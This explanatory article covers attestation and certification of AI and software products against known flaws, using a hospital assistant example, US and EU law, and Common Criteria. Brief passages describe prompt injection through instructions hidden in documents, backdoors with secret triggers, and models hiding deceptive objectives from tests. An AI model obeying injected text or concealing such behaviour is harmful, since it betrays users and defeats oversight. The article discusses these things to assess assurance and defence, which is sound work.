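# Attestation and certification of AI systems against known flaws

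## What is claimed when an AI system is attested free of known flaws?

An attestation is a signed statement by a responsible party that a product, or the process used to make it, has a stated property. Certification is such a statement from a body other than the maker. Both are common in software, where customers and governments want some assurance about security before they install a product. A buyer of an AI system may likewise ask for a statement that the system is "free of known flaws". A flaw here means any condition or behaviour of an AI system that permits a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harm. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break the product's security. People disagree about which behaviours count as flaws, but the phrase would be unclear even if they agreed.

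Suppose a hospital wants an assistant to draft discharge summaries, in which ward staff tell a patient's own doctor what happened during the stay and which medicines to continue. A supplier builds one on an open-weight language model, which means anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. An open-source library loads the weights and runs the model. The supplier's application code searches an index of patient notes and hospital guidelines, gives the model the relevant passages, and saves the draft through a connector to the hospital's record system, where a doctor corrects and signs it. A smaller model, called a safeguard classifier, screens requests and drafts and blocks those it flags as dangerous. All of this runs on the hospital's own servers. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls such private deployments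 common in finance, healthcare and government. Before switching the assistant on, the hospital asks the supplier for a signed letter stating that the assistant is free of known flaws.

### Who speaks, who checks and who answers

Most of the vocabulary comes from industrial standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international glossary for testing and certification, classifies the work by who does it. In the hospital's case, the supplier is the first party, and the hospital is the second because it has an interest in using the product. The third party would be a laboratory that is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user. A consultant who acts for the supplier and under its control is still doing first-party work.

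Attestation comes at the end of that work and is the issue of a statement, following a decision, that someone has demonstrated that the product meets specified requirements. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a page from a European cloud-computing project, reproduces the ISO/IEC definition and its notes, which call a supplier's attestation a declaration and an independent body's a certification. A buyer's attestation has no name of its own. Electropedia's *first-party attestation* entry deprecates the popular term "self-certification" because readers could mistake it for the work of a certification body. The *certification* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is looser, listing third-party attestation beside a general assessment of a system's security controls and a qualification that a person earns by taking a course. The word "certified" on a brochure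 therefore means little unless the reader knows who did the certifying and against what requirements.

An audit is the checking, as distinct from the attestation statement. ISO/IEC defines it as a process of obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets requirements set beforehand. This definition does not require the auditor to be an outsider. For the most capable AI systems, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for work by third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information. It also separates verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system. An auditor who confirms that the supplier ran its 500 test cases has verified a claim, while one who writes and runs new cases has evaluated the assistant and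 may well get a different result from the supplier's.

According to the ISO/IEC notes, the assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees", so a signer's liability has to come from a contract or a statute. One such statute is the EU's AI Act. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 47* page, the provider of a high-risk AI system will have to draw up a declaration of conformity, and in doing so assumes responsibility for compliance. The declaration must state that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 5 EU Declaration of Conformity*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex. Article 47 covers every high-risk system, so a provider that has paid an outside body for a check must still sign the declaration and take responsibility. That responsibility is for meeting the Act's own requirements, which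 is not the same as being free of flaws.

### A person's statement and a processor's report

"Attestation" can mean a statement that a product meets requirements, but computer engineers also use the word for a process in which a machine signs measurements held securely in its hardware so that a requester can check them. NIST's glossary gives both meanings. SLSA's *Software attestations*, from a project that publishes rules for securing software builds, warns readers not to confuse the two.

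A software attestation in SLSA's sense is a machine-readable statement about a file. It identifies its subject by a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if any byte changes. It also contains a predicate, which is the assertion about that file, and a signature. For the hospital, the subject might be the weights file, the predicate "our malware scan of 1 October found nothing", and the signature the supplier's. The signature establishes who made the statement but not whether the scan was any good.

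Hardware attestation is the processor's signed report. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes specifications for security chips, describes the steps in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026). The manufacturer builds a unique key pair into a device and issues a certificate for it. The device signs claims about its own state and sends them, with the certificate, to a verifier, which checks them against a policy and then grants or withholds some privilege. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an architecture document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, adds that a device can measure its software in layers. Start-up code in read-only memory measures the next program before launching it, that program measures the core of the operating system, and so on upwards. The verifier can compare the results with reference values. In one of the document's examples, which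 fits the hospital closely, a healthcare system refuses to send electronic records to a machine not known to be in a good state.

Birkholz and colleagues qualify "good" with the phrase "for some value of 'good'". In practice, "good" means that the measurements satisfy the verifier's policy. The Trusted Computing Group concedes that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies the same limit to models, because hardware attestation shows that the approved model ran, but a poorly trained model will still pass. For the hospital, attestation can connect the supplier's letter to the server. The letter covers a file with a certain hash, and the hardware report is evidence that the server loaded a file with that hash.

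### The parts of the claim

The phrase "the assistant is free of known flaws" leaves at least six things unspecified. The middle column of the table below describes each gap, and the right-hand column gives wording the hospital could hold the supplier to.

| Part of the claim | What the bare phrase leaves open | A fuller version for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact and version | Which files "the assistant" covers | Hashes of the weights and classifier, release number of the library, build number of the application, dated copy of the index |
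| List of flaws | Known to whom, and recorded where | Entries in CVE, the public list of disclosed software vulnerabilities, for every component, plus a named set of model failures |
| Date | When the list was current | The list as it stood on 1 October 2026 |
| Conditions of use | Any use at all | Drafts for adult wards, in English, with a doctor signing each one |
| Evidence | "We tested it" | Scan reports, test cases, sample sizes and failure rates |
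| Signer | A company's name | A named officer with authority to bind the supplier |

Leaving out the date does the most damage, because both the product and what is known about its flaws can change after the statement is signed. The product changes most often through its index, which is updated each time somebody uploads a guideline. Even if nobody touches a file, a researcher's disclosure on Friday can make Monday's statement false. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to state the conditions under which they are valid and to lapse automatically when those conditions fail.

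ISO/IEC distinguishes verification, which can confirm claims about events that have already occurred or results already obtained, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. The supplier's test results cover last month's runs, but the hospital cares about next winter's patients. Extending the results to those patients takes judgment, and that judgment is weaker if the conditions of use change, for example if the wards start using the assistant for something else.

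*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a usable standard for evidence. It calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not justify inferring it. A fragile claim may still be true, but the hospital has less reason to believe it than an official attestation would suggest.

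### Three claims of very different strength

Let F be the set of all flaws the assistant has under the stated conditions of use. Let K be the set of flaws people know about on the stated date, and let L be a published list drawn from K.

- "Free of flaws" means that F is empty.
- "Free of known flaws" means that F and K have no member in common.
- "Free of the flaws on this list" means that F and L have no member in common.

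Each claim implies those below it but not those above it. A system can pass every entry on L and still have a flaw that newspapers reported last week, if whoever maintains L has not added it.

Nobody can attest the first claim in the strict sense. ISO/IEC defines a specified requirement as a stated need or expectation, and "no flaws" does not state what the product must do or avoid. The middle claim depends on whose knowledge counts. If K means what the supplier knows, a supplier that never looks for flaws can sign honestly, while one that searches hard makes its own statement harder to sign. If K means what anyone knows, including an attacker who has told no one, the supplier cannot check the claim. The supplier and the hospital can check the same thing only if the claim is about a list.

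The strength of the claim also depends on which flaws are listed. An entry such as "follows instructions hidden in a scanned referral letter" can be tested, at least for particular letters, but an entry such as "contains a backdoor", meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present, does not lend itself to testing. Seth and Sankarapu explain, for hidden objectives, that a model with a property that stays hidden during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They accept behavioural tests as sufficient for showing that a capability is present, or for bounding bias and robustness, but not for showing that a hidden objective or deception is absent. Theirs is a position paper, but this argument rests on logic and needs no experiment. It also applies to a backdoor whose trigger the tester does not know.

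### The layers of the system

The assistant can have flaws in at least six places. The training data may contain outdated dosing advice. The weights may produce summaries that omit an allergy when the notes run long. The library that runs the model may have a bug that lets a malicious file execute code as it loads. The application code may mix up two patients' notes, the safeguard classifier may let a dangerous draft through, and the connector to the record system may have permission to overwrite entries it only needs to read.

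Control over these layers depends on the deployment. Zhou and colleagues note that when a model sits behind a public interface, its provider controls the model, the software that runs it and the interface, but exposes only the interface. A supplier building on such a service could not compute a hash of the weights, so it could not identify exactly which artifact its attestation covered. It could compute that hash for the open-weight model on the hospital's own servers.

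Attesting that each layer of an AI system is free of known flaws does not establish that the whole system is. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) divides vulnerabilities into conventional ones, in hardware and software, and AI-based ones, and describes how they combine. For example, an attacker may use an ordinary code-injection bug to alter what the model reads, inserting text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions, which is called prompt injection. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat the assessment of one component as sufficient for the system.

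The layers also differ in how anyone can check a repair. Suppose the library's bug comes from accepting a length value in a file header without checking it. The patch adds a line that rejects impossible values. A reviewer can read the line, trace the routes by which a file reaches it, and see that oversized values no longer get through. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) contrasts such human-written instructions with the probabilistic rules a model learns from data. If the supplier retrains the model to stop it omitting allergies, the result is a new file of numbers in which no line corresponds to allergies. The supplier instead reruns the summaries that went wrong, adds some new ones and counts the failures. *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that models also lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, so a tester often has no clear boundary between "fixed" and "not fixed".

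Prompt injection also has a structural cause. The supplier's instructions, the doctor's request and the text of a referral letter all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text), and Zhou and colleagues find nothing in current models that enforces a boundary between them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the usual defences as attempts to overlay a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that does not have one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC advises assuming that some risk always remains, and perhaps not using a language model where the system cannot tolerate that risk.

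The contrast with ordinary software has exceptions on both sides. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) observes that small code changes often fix conventional vulnerabilities while many well-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix, but it also cites Spectre, a class of processor vulnerabilities that engineers regard as unpatchable in general. On the AI side, a model's internal activity can be examined as well as its test results. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which simple classifiers applied to this activity caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. Such methods need access to the weights, which the hospital's supplier has. Seth and Sankarapu still judge the field too immature to support, on its own, a claim that flaws are absent.

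### Process, origin and behaviour

A supplier's letter can contain three kinds of claim, which suppliers can easily confuse. A process claim describes how people worked, for instance that two engineers review each change and a scan precedes each release. A claim about origin and contents describes what is in the product and where it came from, for instance that the weights file is byte for byte the one its publisher released. A behaviour claim describes what the assistant does when somebody uses it.

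Signatures are best suited to claims about a model's origin and contents. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose binding such claims to the hash of the exact file, so that a signature for one model is not valid for another. Their training claims cover the datasets, code, settings and computing environment behind a model. Their release claims cover its file format, any embedded code, scan results and the permissions it needs. An automatic gate then admits, quarantines or blocks the file. Tan and colleagues present a design and an evaluation plan but no results yet, and they state that integrity checks cannot rule out bad behaviour such as a backdoor. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) similarly concludes that existing documentation, including the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of components, improves the reporting of origins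 but rarely provides verifiable evidence that a model is secure.

The supplier could therefore truthfully attest that it followed its release procedure and that every file matches its published hash, even if the assistant omits an allergy from one summary in fifty. To learn about these omissions, the hospital needs a behaviour claim that states what kind of notes the supplier tested, how many summaries it checked and how many omissions it found.

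## What have laws required software makers to attest about known flaws?

The hospital needs someone to write test cases to find omitted allergies, but for the open-source library that loads the model, it can start from a public list. The software industry has recorded disclosed vulnerabilities under common identifiers since 1999. Lawmakers have tried to base a duty to attest on that list. In 2022 the US House of Representatives voted to make some federal contractors certify that every component of their products was free of known vulnerabilities, but Congress later dropped the clause. The White House instead told agencies to collect signed statements about how companies develop software, and kept that policy until January 2026. The European Union chose to regulate the product itself, and from December 2027 its Cyber Resilience Act will require most software and connected devices to reach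 the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities".

### How a buyer matches a product to the list

Suppose a researcher finds the library bug described earlier, which lets a malicious weights file run code as it loads. She reports it to the library's maintainers, who request a CVE identifier from an organisation that the CVE Program has authorised to issue them. The identifier is only a year and a serial number. Its record describes the bug, names the product and usually links to a fix, so people discussing the bug know they mean the same one.

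Databases then add the details a scanner needs. The main American one is the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. Its entries can include a severity score from 0 to 10, the type of coding error, and the affected versions in a standard format. For this invented bug, the entry lists versions 2.0 to 2.3.4 as affected and 2.3.5 as the first fixed release.

The hospital still has to find out whether the assistant contains the library, and an SBOM is meant to show this. A useful SBOM lists each component's name, supplier and version, and the other components it depends on. The hospital's scanner reads the supplier's SBOM, finds version 2.3.1 of the library, and reports a match.

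A match shows only that a component is on the list, and an attacker may not be able to use the bug in this particular product. The supplier can usually judge this better than the hospital, and it gives its answer in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which pairs one CVE with one product and allows four answers.

| VEX answer | Facts that would justify it for the library | What the hospital does next |
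|---|---|---|
| Not affected | The supplier removed the vulnerable file loader when it built the assistant | Nothing, while that stays true |
| Affected | The loader is present and will read files from outside | Follows the supplier's advice, such as refusing new weights files until an update arrives |
| Fixed | The supplier moved to version 2.3.5, or copied the patch into its own 2.3.1 | Checks that its servers run the repaired build |
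| Under investigation | The supplier has not yet traced how files reach the loader | Limits exposure and asks again |

"Not affected" needs the most care. A supplier should give a reason for it, for example that the vulnerable code is absent, that it never runs, or that an attacker cannot control what reaches it. The hospital's supplier might argue that the assistant loads only one weights file and checks its hash first. That reason no longer holds if someone in the hospital's IT department loads a different model. A VEX answer is therefore a small attestation that depends on how the software is used, and the hospital mostly has to trust the supplier's reading of the code.

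Matching also produces false alarms and misses real bugs. If the supplier copies the patch into version 2.3.1 without changing the version number, scanners will keep flagging a bug that no longer exists. Missed bugs are harder to notice. Another package in the assistant may carry its own copy of the library under a different name, and if the SBOM omits that copy, the scan will find nothing even though the bug remains.

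### A certificate for every component

In July 2022 the House passed its version of the annual defence bill. Section 6722 required each item on a contractor's bill of materials to be free "from all known vulnerabilities or defects" affecting the security of the product, as quoted in ITPro's *US government set to outlaw leaky software in the military*. FedScoop's *Industry groups criticize ‘vague’ software supply chain amendment to House NDAA* reported that the section applied to Department of Homeland Security contracts. Some coverage wrongly described it as a rule for the Pentagon.

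The House had already passed the same certification wording in October 2021 as a separate bill, U.S. Congress' *DHS Software Supply Chain Risk Management Act of 2021* (2021). The bill would require a company bidding for a contract to submit a planned bill of materials and certify that no item on it had a known vulnerability or defect recorded in the NVD or any other database the department designated. The company would also have to notify the department of each vulnerability it had identified, by whatever means, and of its plan to "mitigate, repair, or resolve" it. Companies with existing contracts would have to provide the same certification and notifications, and update their bills of materials when the contents changed.

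The certification in the 2021 text refers to "all known vulnerabilities" but covers only those listed in named databases. The duty to notify also covers flaws that the company found itself and no database has recorded. The phrase "affecting the security of the end product" leaves some room for interpretation. The hospital's supplier could arguably sign if its VEX answer for the library was "fixed" or "not affected". It could not honestly sign if the answer was "affected", and if the answer was "under investigation", it would not yet know whether it could sign.

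Anne Neuberger, then the Biden administration's deputy national security adviser for cyber, supported the idea. She told CyberScoop in *The Pentagon may require vendors certify their software is free of known* that software makers should be responsible for their products throughout their life, as carmakers are, and that the industry had for too long left users to patch their devices and recover from attacks. Her argument supports a narrower rule than the bill's, because she spoke of patching critical CVEs before sale and the House had written "all". Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, thought the clause would shift the market because developers had long borne no liability for vulnerabilities. He accepted that some vulnerabilities matter much more than others and expected the department's guidance to address that.

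Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, called the requirement misguided. He argued that anyone who had looked at the results of a CVE scan would know that many entries in the NVD are partly wrong or do not apply to the product being scanned, and that there is no good way to filter them out. Harley Geiger, a cybersecurity policy expert, objected that some vulnerabilities are insignificant and that not all vulnerabilities can or should be mitigated. The hospital's supplier, for example, might have to delay a sale to fix a bug in a feature that nobody has switched on.

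*Writing Good Legislation is Hard* (Seifried, 2022), published for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, made nearly the opposite complaint, that the list left too much out. It noted that the CVE Program was recording fewer than 20,000 vulnerabilities a year, while the Python package index held 350,000 packages and its JavaScript counterpart held 2 million. These figures do not measure how many public flaws the list was missing, since most packages may have none to report. Seifried's stronger point is that the list did not cover backdoors or other intentional flaws and gave only limited coverage to cloud services. He also noted that a hosted service can depend on a long chain of other companies' services, and that the clause did not make clear how far down the chain a bill of materials had to go.

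Lorenc and Seifried can both be right. If the list includes many unimportant entries and omits many important flaws, companies will struggle to sign the certificate, and buyers will learn less from it than they would expect from its wording. But Seifried thought that vendors with mature security programmes were probably compliant, or could become so with little extra work, because they already tracked their components and vulnerabilities.

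Four trade groups also wrote to Congress, calling the clause "vague" and "internally inconsistent". It was vague partly about whether a bill of materials had to list only software or every component. It was inconsistent because it included a mitigation plan, which a company would need only if it had an open vulnerability, and such a company could not truthfully certify that it had none. Daniel treated the plan as "wiggle room", and Seifried likewise read the clause as asking companies to address each vulnerability or have a plan to do so. This is probably the sensible reading, but the 2021 bill requires both the certification and the notifications.

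Congress dropped the clause, including the certification and the requirement for an SBOM, from the final text, as FedScoop's *Software supply chain amendment omitted from NDAA text* reported that December. The House approved the compromise bill by 350 votes to 80 and the Senate by 83 to 11, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2023 NDAA*, and President Biden signed it on 23 December 2022. The Act wrote into law FedRAMP, the government's programme for assessing the security of cloud services, and ordered the Defense Department to plan tests of the commercial security products it uses, according to law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *The FY 2023 National Defense Authorization Act* (2022). Both provisions rely on somebody checking the product or service, whereas section 6722 would have relied on the seller's certificate.

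### Signing for the way software is made

The White House had meanwhile chosen a different kind of statement. Its policy grew out of a May 2021 executive order that followed the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders broke into the network software company and planted malicious code in an official update. Better security where the company built its software might have helped. A certificate that the update was free of known vulnerabilities would not have, because only the attackers knew about the code.

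On 14 September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022). It required agencies to use third-party software only from producers who could attest to following NIST's secure development practices. Agencies could also ask for an SBOM but did not have to. They were to collect the attestations within 270 days for critical software and within a year for the rest. A second memorandum, M-23-16, *Update to M-22-18*, extended these deadlines to three and six months after approval of a common form. It also specified that the attestation should come from the producer of the finished product, as the party best placed to ensure its security.

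The form appeared in March 2024. On CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signs that "to the best of my knowledge" the company "presently makes consistent use" of four groups of practices:

- It develops and builds the software in secure environments. This includes separating those environments from one another, logging and auditing access, requiring multi-factor authentication, encrypting credentials where practicable, and monitoring for intrusions.
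- It makes a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy, using automated tools or something comparable to manage vulnerabilities in its own code and in other people's components.
- It keeps records of where the code and components came from, "to the greatest extent feasible".
- It checks for vulnerabilities continually and before each release, has a policy for addressing what it finds before release, and runs a programme through which outsiders can report vulnerabilities.

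A company could sign all of this while selling a product with a known vulnerability. Suppose the hospital were a federal one, run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, and the supplier's scanner had flagged the library. The supplier would need a policy for addressing the finding, but the form does not define "address", and the policy might allow a release with a documented risk. The form also excludes third-party components built into the product, such as the library. The supplier would attest to how it manages those components, and the library's maintainers would not sign the form.

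A statement about practices can stay true longer than a statement about flaws. A new CVE can make "no known vulnerabilities" false overnight, even though the company's practices haven't changed. CISA could therefore make the attestation binding for future versions of a named product, until the company notified its customers that its practices no longer conformed. A company that could not sign had to identify the practices it was missing, describe what it did to reduce the risk, and submit a plan with milestones. Here the plan was clearly an alternative to a full attestation, although the agency using the software still needed an extension or waiver from OMB. A company could also attach an approved outside assessor's report in place of its own signature. A wilfully false statement could be a crime.

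OMB withdrew both memoranda on 23 January 2026. In memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) wrote that the old policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", diverted agencies from setting requirements suited to their own needs, and ignored the threat from insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set their own assurance policies. They may keep using the common form, and they may require by contract that a current SBOM be provided on request. For a cloud platform, the SBOM should describe the live production environment. Lawyers at Covington wrote in *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) that it is uncertain whether agencies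 will develop their own processes, and how fast.

The charge that the form was burdensome looks weak. In CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds 'burdensome' Biden-era secure software memo*, Nick Leiserson, who worked on cyber policy in the Biden White House, answered it with the government's estimate that the form took three hours and 20 minutes. That estimate covers gathering information and completing the paperwork, but not the work of building the practices from nothing. SAFECode, an industry group that promotes secure development, did not find the attestation especially burdensome either, though its reasoning concerned organisations with mature security programmes. Its main complaint had been that the form used only part of NIST's framework. It now worries that vendors will have to prepare a separate package for each agency, and that agencies will use scarce expertise to write their own requirements.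 Leiserson made a similar point about many forms replacing a common one.

Vought's word "unproven" is easier to defend. Neither critic cites evidence that companies that signed the form later shipped software with fewer vulnerabilities. SAFECode also observed that vendors only had to state that they followed the practices, without producing a document describing their process and the records it generates. That made the form easy to complete but left agencies with little to check. Vought's memorandum also offers no evidence that tailored requirements will do better.

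NIST extended the same framework to AI in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A), finalized on 26 July 2024. This AI profile adds practices and tasks specific to AI development. NIST intended it for companies that produce models, companies that build systems on those models, and buyers of the systems. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had commissioned the profile, but this did not withdraw the profile, which was only ever guidance. The common form came out four months before the profile and drew on the general framework, so a company that signed it was not attesting to the AI-specific practices. M-26-05 points agencies to the general framework without naming the AI profile. A buyer such as the hospital could still write the profile into a contract, and would then have a process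 claim about how the supplier handles its model.

### The European rule on known exploitable vulnerabilities

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must ensure, on the basis of a risk assessment, that these products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when sold. The manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, as under the AI Act, and for most products it may do the conformity assessment itself.

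The word "exploitable" makes this requirement narrower than section 6722's. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operational conditions. A bug in code that never runs would fall outside that definition, so a well-founded VEX answer of "not affected" comes close to what a manufacturer would need to show. A vulnerability can be exploitable before any attack has happened, and the Act has a separate term, "actively exploited", for those that a malicious actor has already used. The requirement also does not provide for a mitigation plan as a substitute. On a plain reading, if the hospital's supplier knows that outsiders can get a malicious file to the library, it has to repair the bug or block the route before it sells the assistant.

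The Act does not define "known", so it is again unclear whose knowledge counts. A manufacturer can check the public databases, and it can hardly deny knowing what a researcher has reported to it directly. Manufacturers also have less reason to stay ignorant than they would under a bare promise, because the Act separately requires them to test their products regularly, keep an SBOM covering at least the top-level components, and have a policy for receiving vulnerability reports. An SBOM that lists only top-level components could still miss a copy of the library inside another package.

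These duties take effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities, giving an early warning within 24 hours of learning of one. The requirements for the product itself apply from 11 December 2027. Beyond the promise they make at the time of sale, manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities that come to light later, for a support period that is normally at least five years. A certificate alone would not oblige them to keep repairing the product.

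The Cyber Resilience Act has no general exemption for AI products. An assistant sold to run on the hospital's own servers is software with a network connection, so the Act would apply to the whole product, including the parts that contain a model. The Act does not cover a model offered purely as an online service, unless the model performs remote processing that a covered product needs for one of its functions and that the product's manufacturer is responsible for. It also does not cover products that fall under the EU's medical device regulation, so if the assistant counted as a medical device, that regulation's security requirements would apply instead. For high-risk AI systems covered by both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

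The Act is about security, so an assistant that omits an allergy from a summary with no attacker involved would not breach this rule. Prompt injection is a harder case because it is widely known, attackers can use it under practical conditions, and the NCSC advises assuming that some risk always remains. Read literally, the rule might keep any product off the market if its model reads text from strangers. The reference to a risk assessment gives manufacturers an argument against such a strict reading. Whether the rule applies may also depend on whether a general weakness of language models counts as a vulnerability of one product, which is close to the question of whether models belong on the CVE list.

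### More entries on the list

Attesting to the absence of known vulnerabilities gets harder as people find more of them. The CVE Program published about 40,000 records in 2024, or around 110 a day across all software, roughly twice the yearly figure that Seifried gave in 2022. Few will concern any one product, but a supplier has to look through them to know which. The count also depends on who records what, so the increase does not mean that software has become twice as bad. Linux kernel developers, for instance, began issuing their own identifiers in February 2024 and assign them to a wide range of bug fixes.

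The same month, NIST slowed its work on the NVD, and thousands of new records went without severity scores or standardised version data. A vulnerability in such a record is public, and so known in the ordinary sense, but a scanner that depends on the NVD's version data will not match it to version 2.3.1 of the library. If the promise in the hospital's letter is "no known vulnerabilities in the NVD", the parties could reasonably disagree about whether such an entry counts.

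AI systems have begun to add to the list. In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, had discovered a flaw, now listed as CVE-2025-6965, in SQLite, a database library that a great many products contain. We can't infer from one discovery how much of the list's growth comes from AI, but signed statements will go out of date sooner as flaws become easier to find. A truthful letter about any product with an affected version of SQLite went out of date when that record appeared. A dated letter is therefore worth much more to the hospital if the supplier also agrees to send a VEX answer within a fixed number of days whenever a new entry matches the SBOM.

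## Have security certificates for software and hardware been reliable?

Even a dated letter with promised updates comes from a company that wants the sale, so the hospital might prefer a certificate from an outside body. Makers of smartcards, firewalls and operating systems have been buying security certificates for about 25 years, and researchers can now compare many of those certificates with the flaws found in the products. The record is mixed. Products certified at high levels have had serious flaws, and at least one certified product had publicly known vulnerabilities on the day it was certified. But products certified to stricter requirements tended to have less severe vulnerabilities than other certified products.

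### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

Most of the evidence concerns Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of hardware and software. The maker first writes a security target, a document that states which part of the product the evaluation covers, which security functions that part must perform, what the maker assumes about the environment the product will be used in, and how thorough the checks will be. Makers often start from a protection profile, which *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes as a set of requirements for one kind of product, such as operating systems or databases, regardless of who builds it.

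The maker then pays a private laboratory, accredited under a national scheme, to check the product against the security target. The laboratory reads the maker's documents, runs tests, searches public sources for vulnerabilities in the product and tries to exploit the ones it finds. It reports to a government body, such as Germany's BSI or France's ANSSI, which decides whether to issue the certificate. The process costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and takes months or even years, according to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023).

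The certificate states an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7. A higher level means that the laboratory examined more evidence in more depth, not that the product has more security features. The certificate covers one version in a fixed configuration. A maker can add minor changes through a "maintenance update", but larger ones need a new evaluation. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) warns that makers may therefore hesitate to improve a certified product, leaving vulnerabilities in it longer than necessary.

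The security target gives the maker much control over the result. The hospital's supplier could have its assistant evaluated on the assumption that every weights file comes from a trusted source. The library bug that lets a malicious file run code would then fall outside the evaluation, but the certificate would still carry the assistant's name. Janovsky and colleagues found a real case in a certified network camera, whose certification report stated that attackers had "no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network", so the laboratory probably never tested the network interface. The same research group reported in *Chain of trust* (2024) that some makers responded to a vulnerability by narrowing the scope of the certificate instead of fixing and recertifying the product.

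### Certified products and the public list

Janovsky and colleagues collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. They wrote software that compares each product's name, maker and version with entries in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Two of the researchers checked the software's matches for a random sample of 100 certificates and found 89% of the matches correct.

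The software linked at least one vulnerability to 88 of the active certificates and 274 of the archived ones, or about 7% of the total. That figure is probably too low, because the software found a matching product entry for only 684 certificates and could not assess the others. It linked a vulnerability to just over half of those 684, but that share is probably too high, because a product often gets its entry when somebody reports a vulnerability in it.

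For a claim about known flaws, when vulnerabilities became public matters more than how many there were. About 41% were already in the NVD when the product was certified. Some of these will be false alarms, because products can be patched without a new version number and the certification documents do not list the patches. But one maker fixed three CVEs in a maintenance update three years after certification, and all three had been public before the product was first certified. Other updates described a vulnerability as outside the certificate's scope, with the reasoning left to a confidential report. The remaining 59% became public after certification, so no laboratory could have found them on a list of known vulnerabilities.

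Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products that had undergone more scrutiny had fewer or milder vulnerabilities, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The assurance level had almost no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities (−0.02) but was negatively correlated with their average severity (−0.28). Six of the nine individual requirements they examined, including test coverage and vulnerability assessment, correlated with severity at between −0.24 and −0.35. The researchers call this a strong relationship, though most statisticians would call it weak to moderate. It may also arise partly because small, simple products can reach a high level more easily and may have milder flaws anyway.

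These figures leave out smartcards, one of the main uses of Common Criteria, because that industry rarely reports its flaws through CVE. The study also has no comparison group of uncertified products, so it can suggest which requirements are worth having, but not whether certification makes a product safer.

### Two flaws in certified chips

For smartcards, the best evidence comes from individual cases. An RSA key pair depends on two large secret primes, and anyone who can work them out from the public key can sign or decrypt as the owner. A library from the chipmaker Infineon chose primes with a particular structure that made them much easier to find than random ones. CRoCS's *ROCA*, a page by the Masaryk University researchers who disclosed the flaw in 2017, reports that the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified at Common Criteria level 5 and above, and under FIPS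 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. Estonia's national identity cards were affected, though state officials had seen no evidence of identity theft, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), a technical blog post.

The certificates gave Estonia little warning of the flaw in its card. In June 2017 an Austrian provider sent EU governments a notice that named two affected card products and the company that assembled them, but not Infineon. The Estonian card used a different certified chip with the same library, and Estonia's government learned of the problem only in September, shortly before an election in which people could vote online with the cards. Janovsky and colleagues later automatically linked 16 certificates to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to those 16. Even then, a search starting from the two products in the notice would have missed Estonia's card unless an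 expert had realised that the products had the library in common.

*ROCA BLAMING INFINEON IS THE EASY WAY OUT* (2017), a commentary from the security company RSA, argues that the flaw got through evaluation because Infineon's fast method of generating primes was never part of it. On this account, the laboratory checked whether the chip carried out its functions securely, but not whether the underlying method was sound. If so, the laboratory was not careless, but buyers could not rely on the certificate to show that the chip's keys were strong, and strong keys are much of the reason for buying such a chip.

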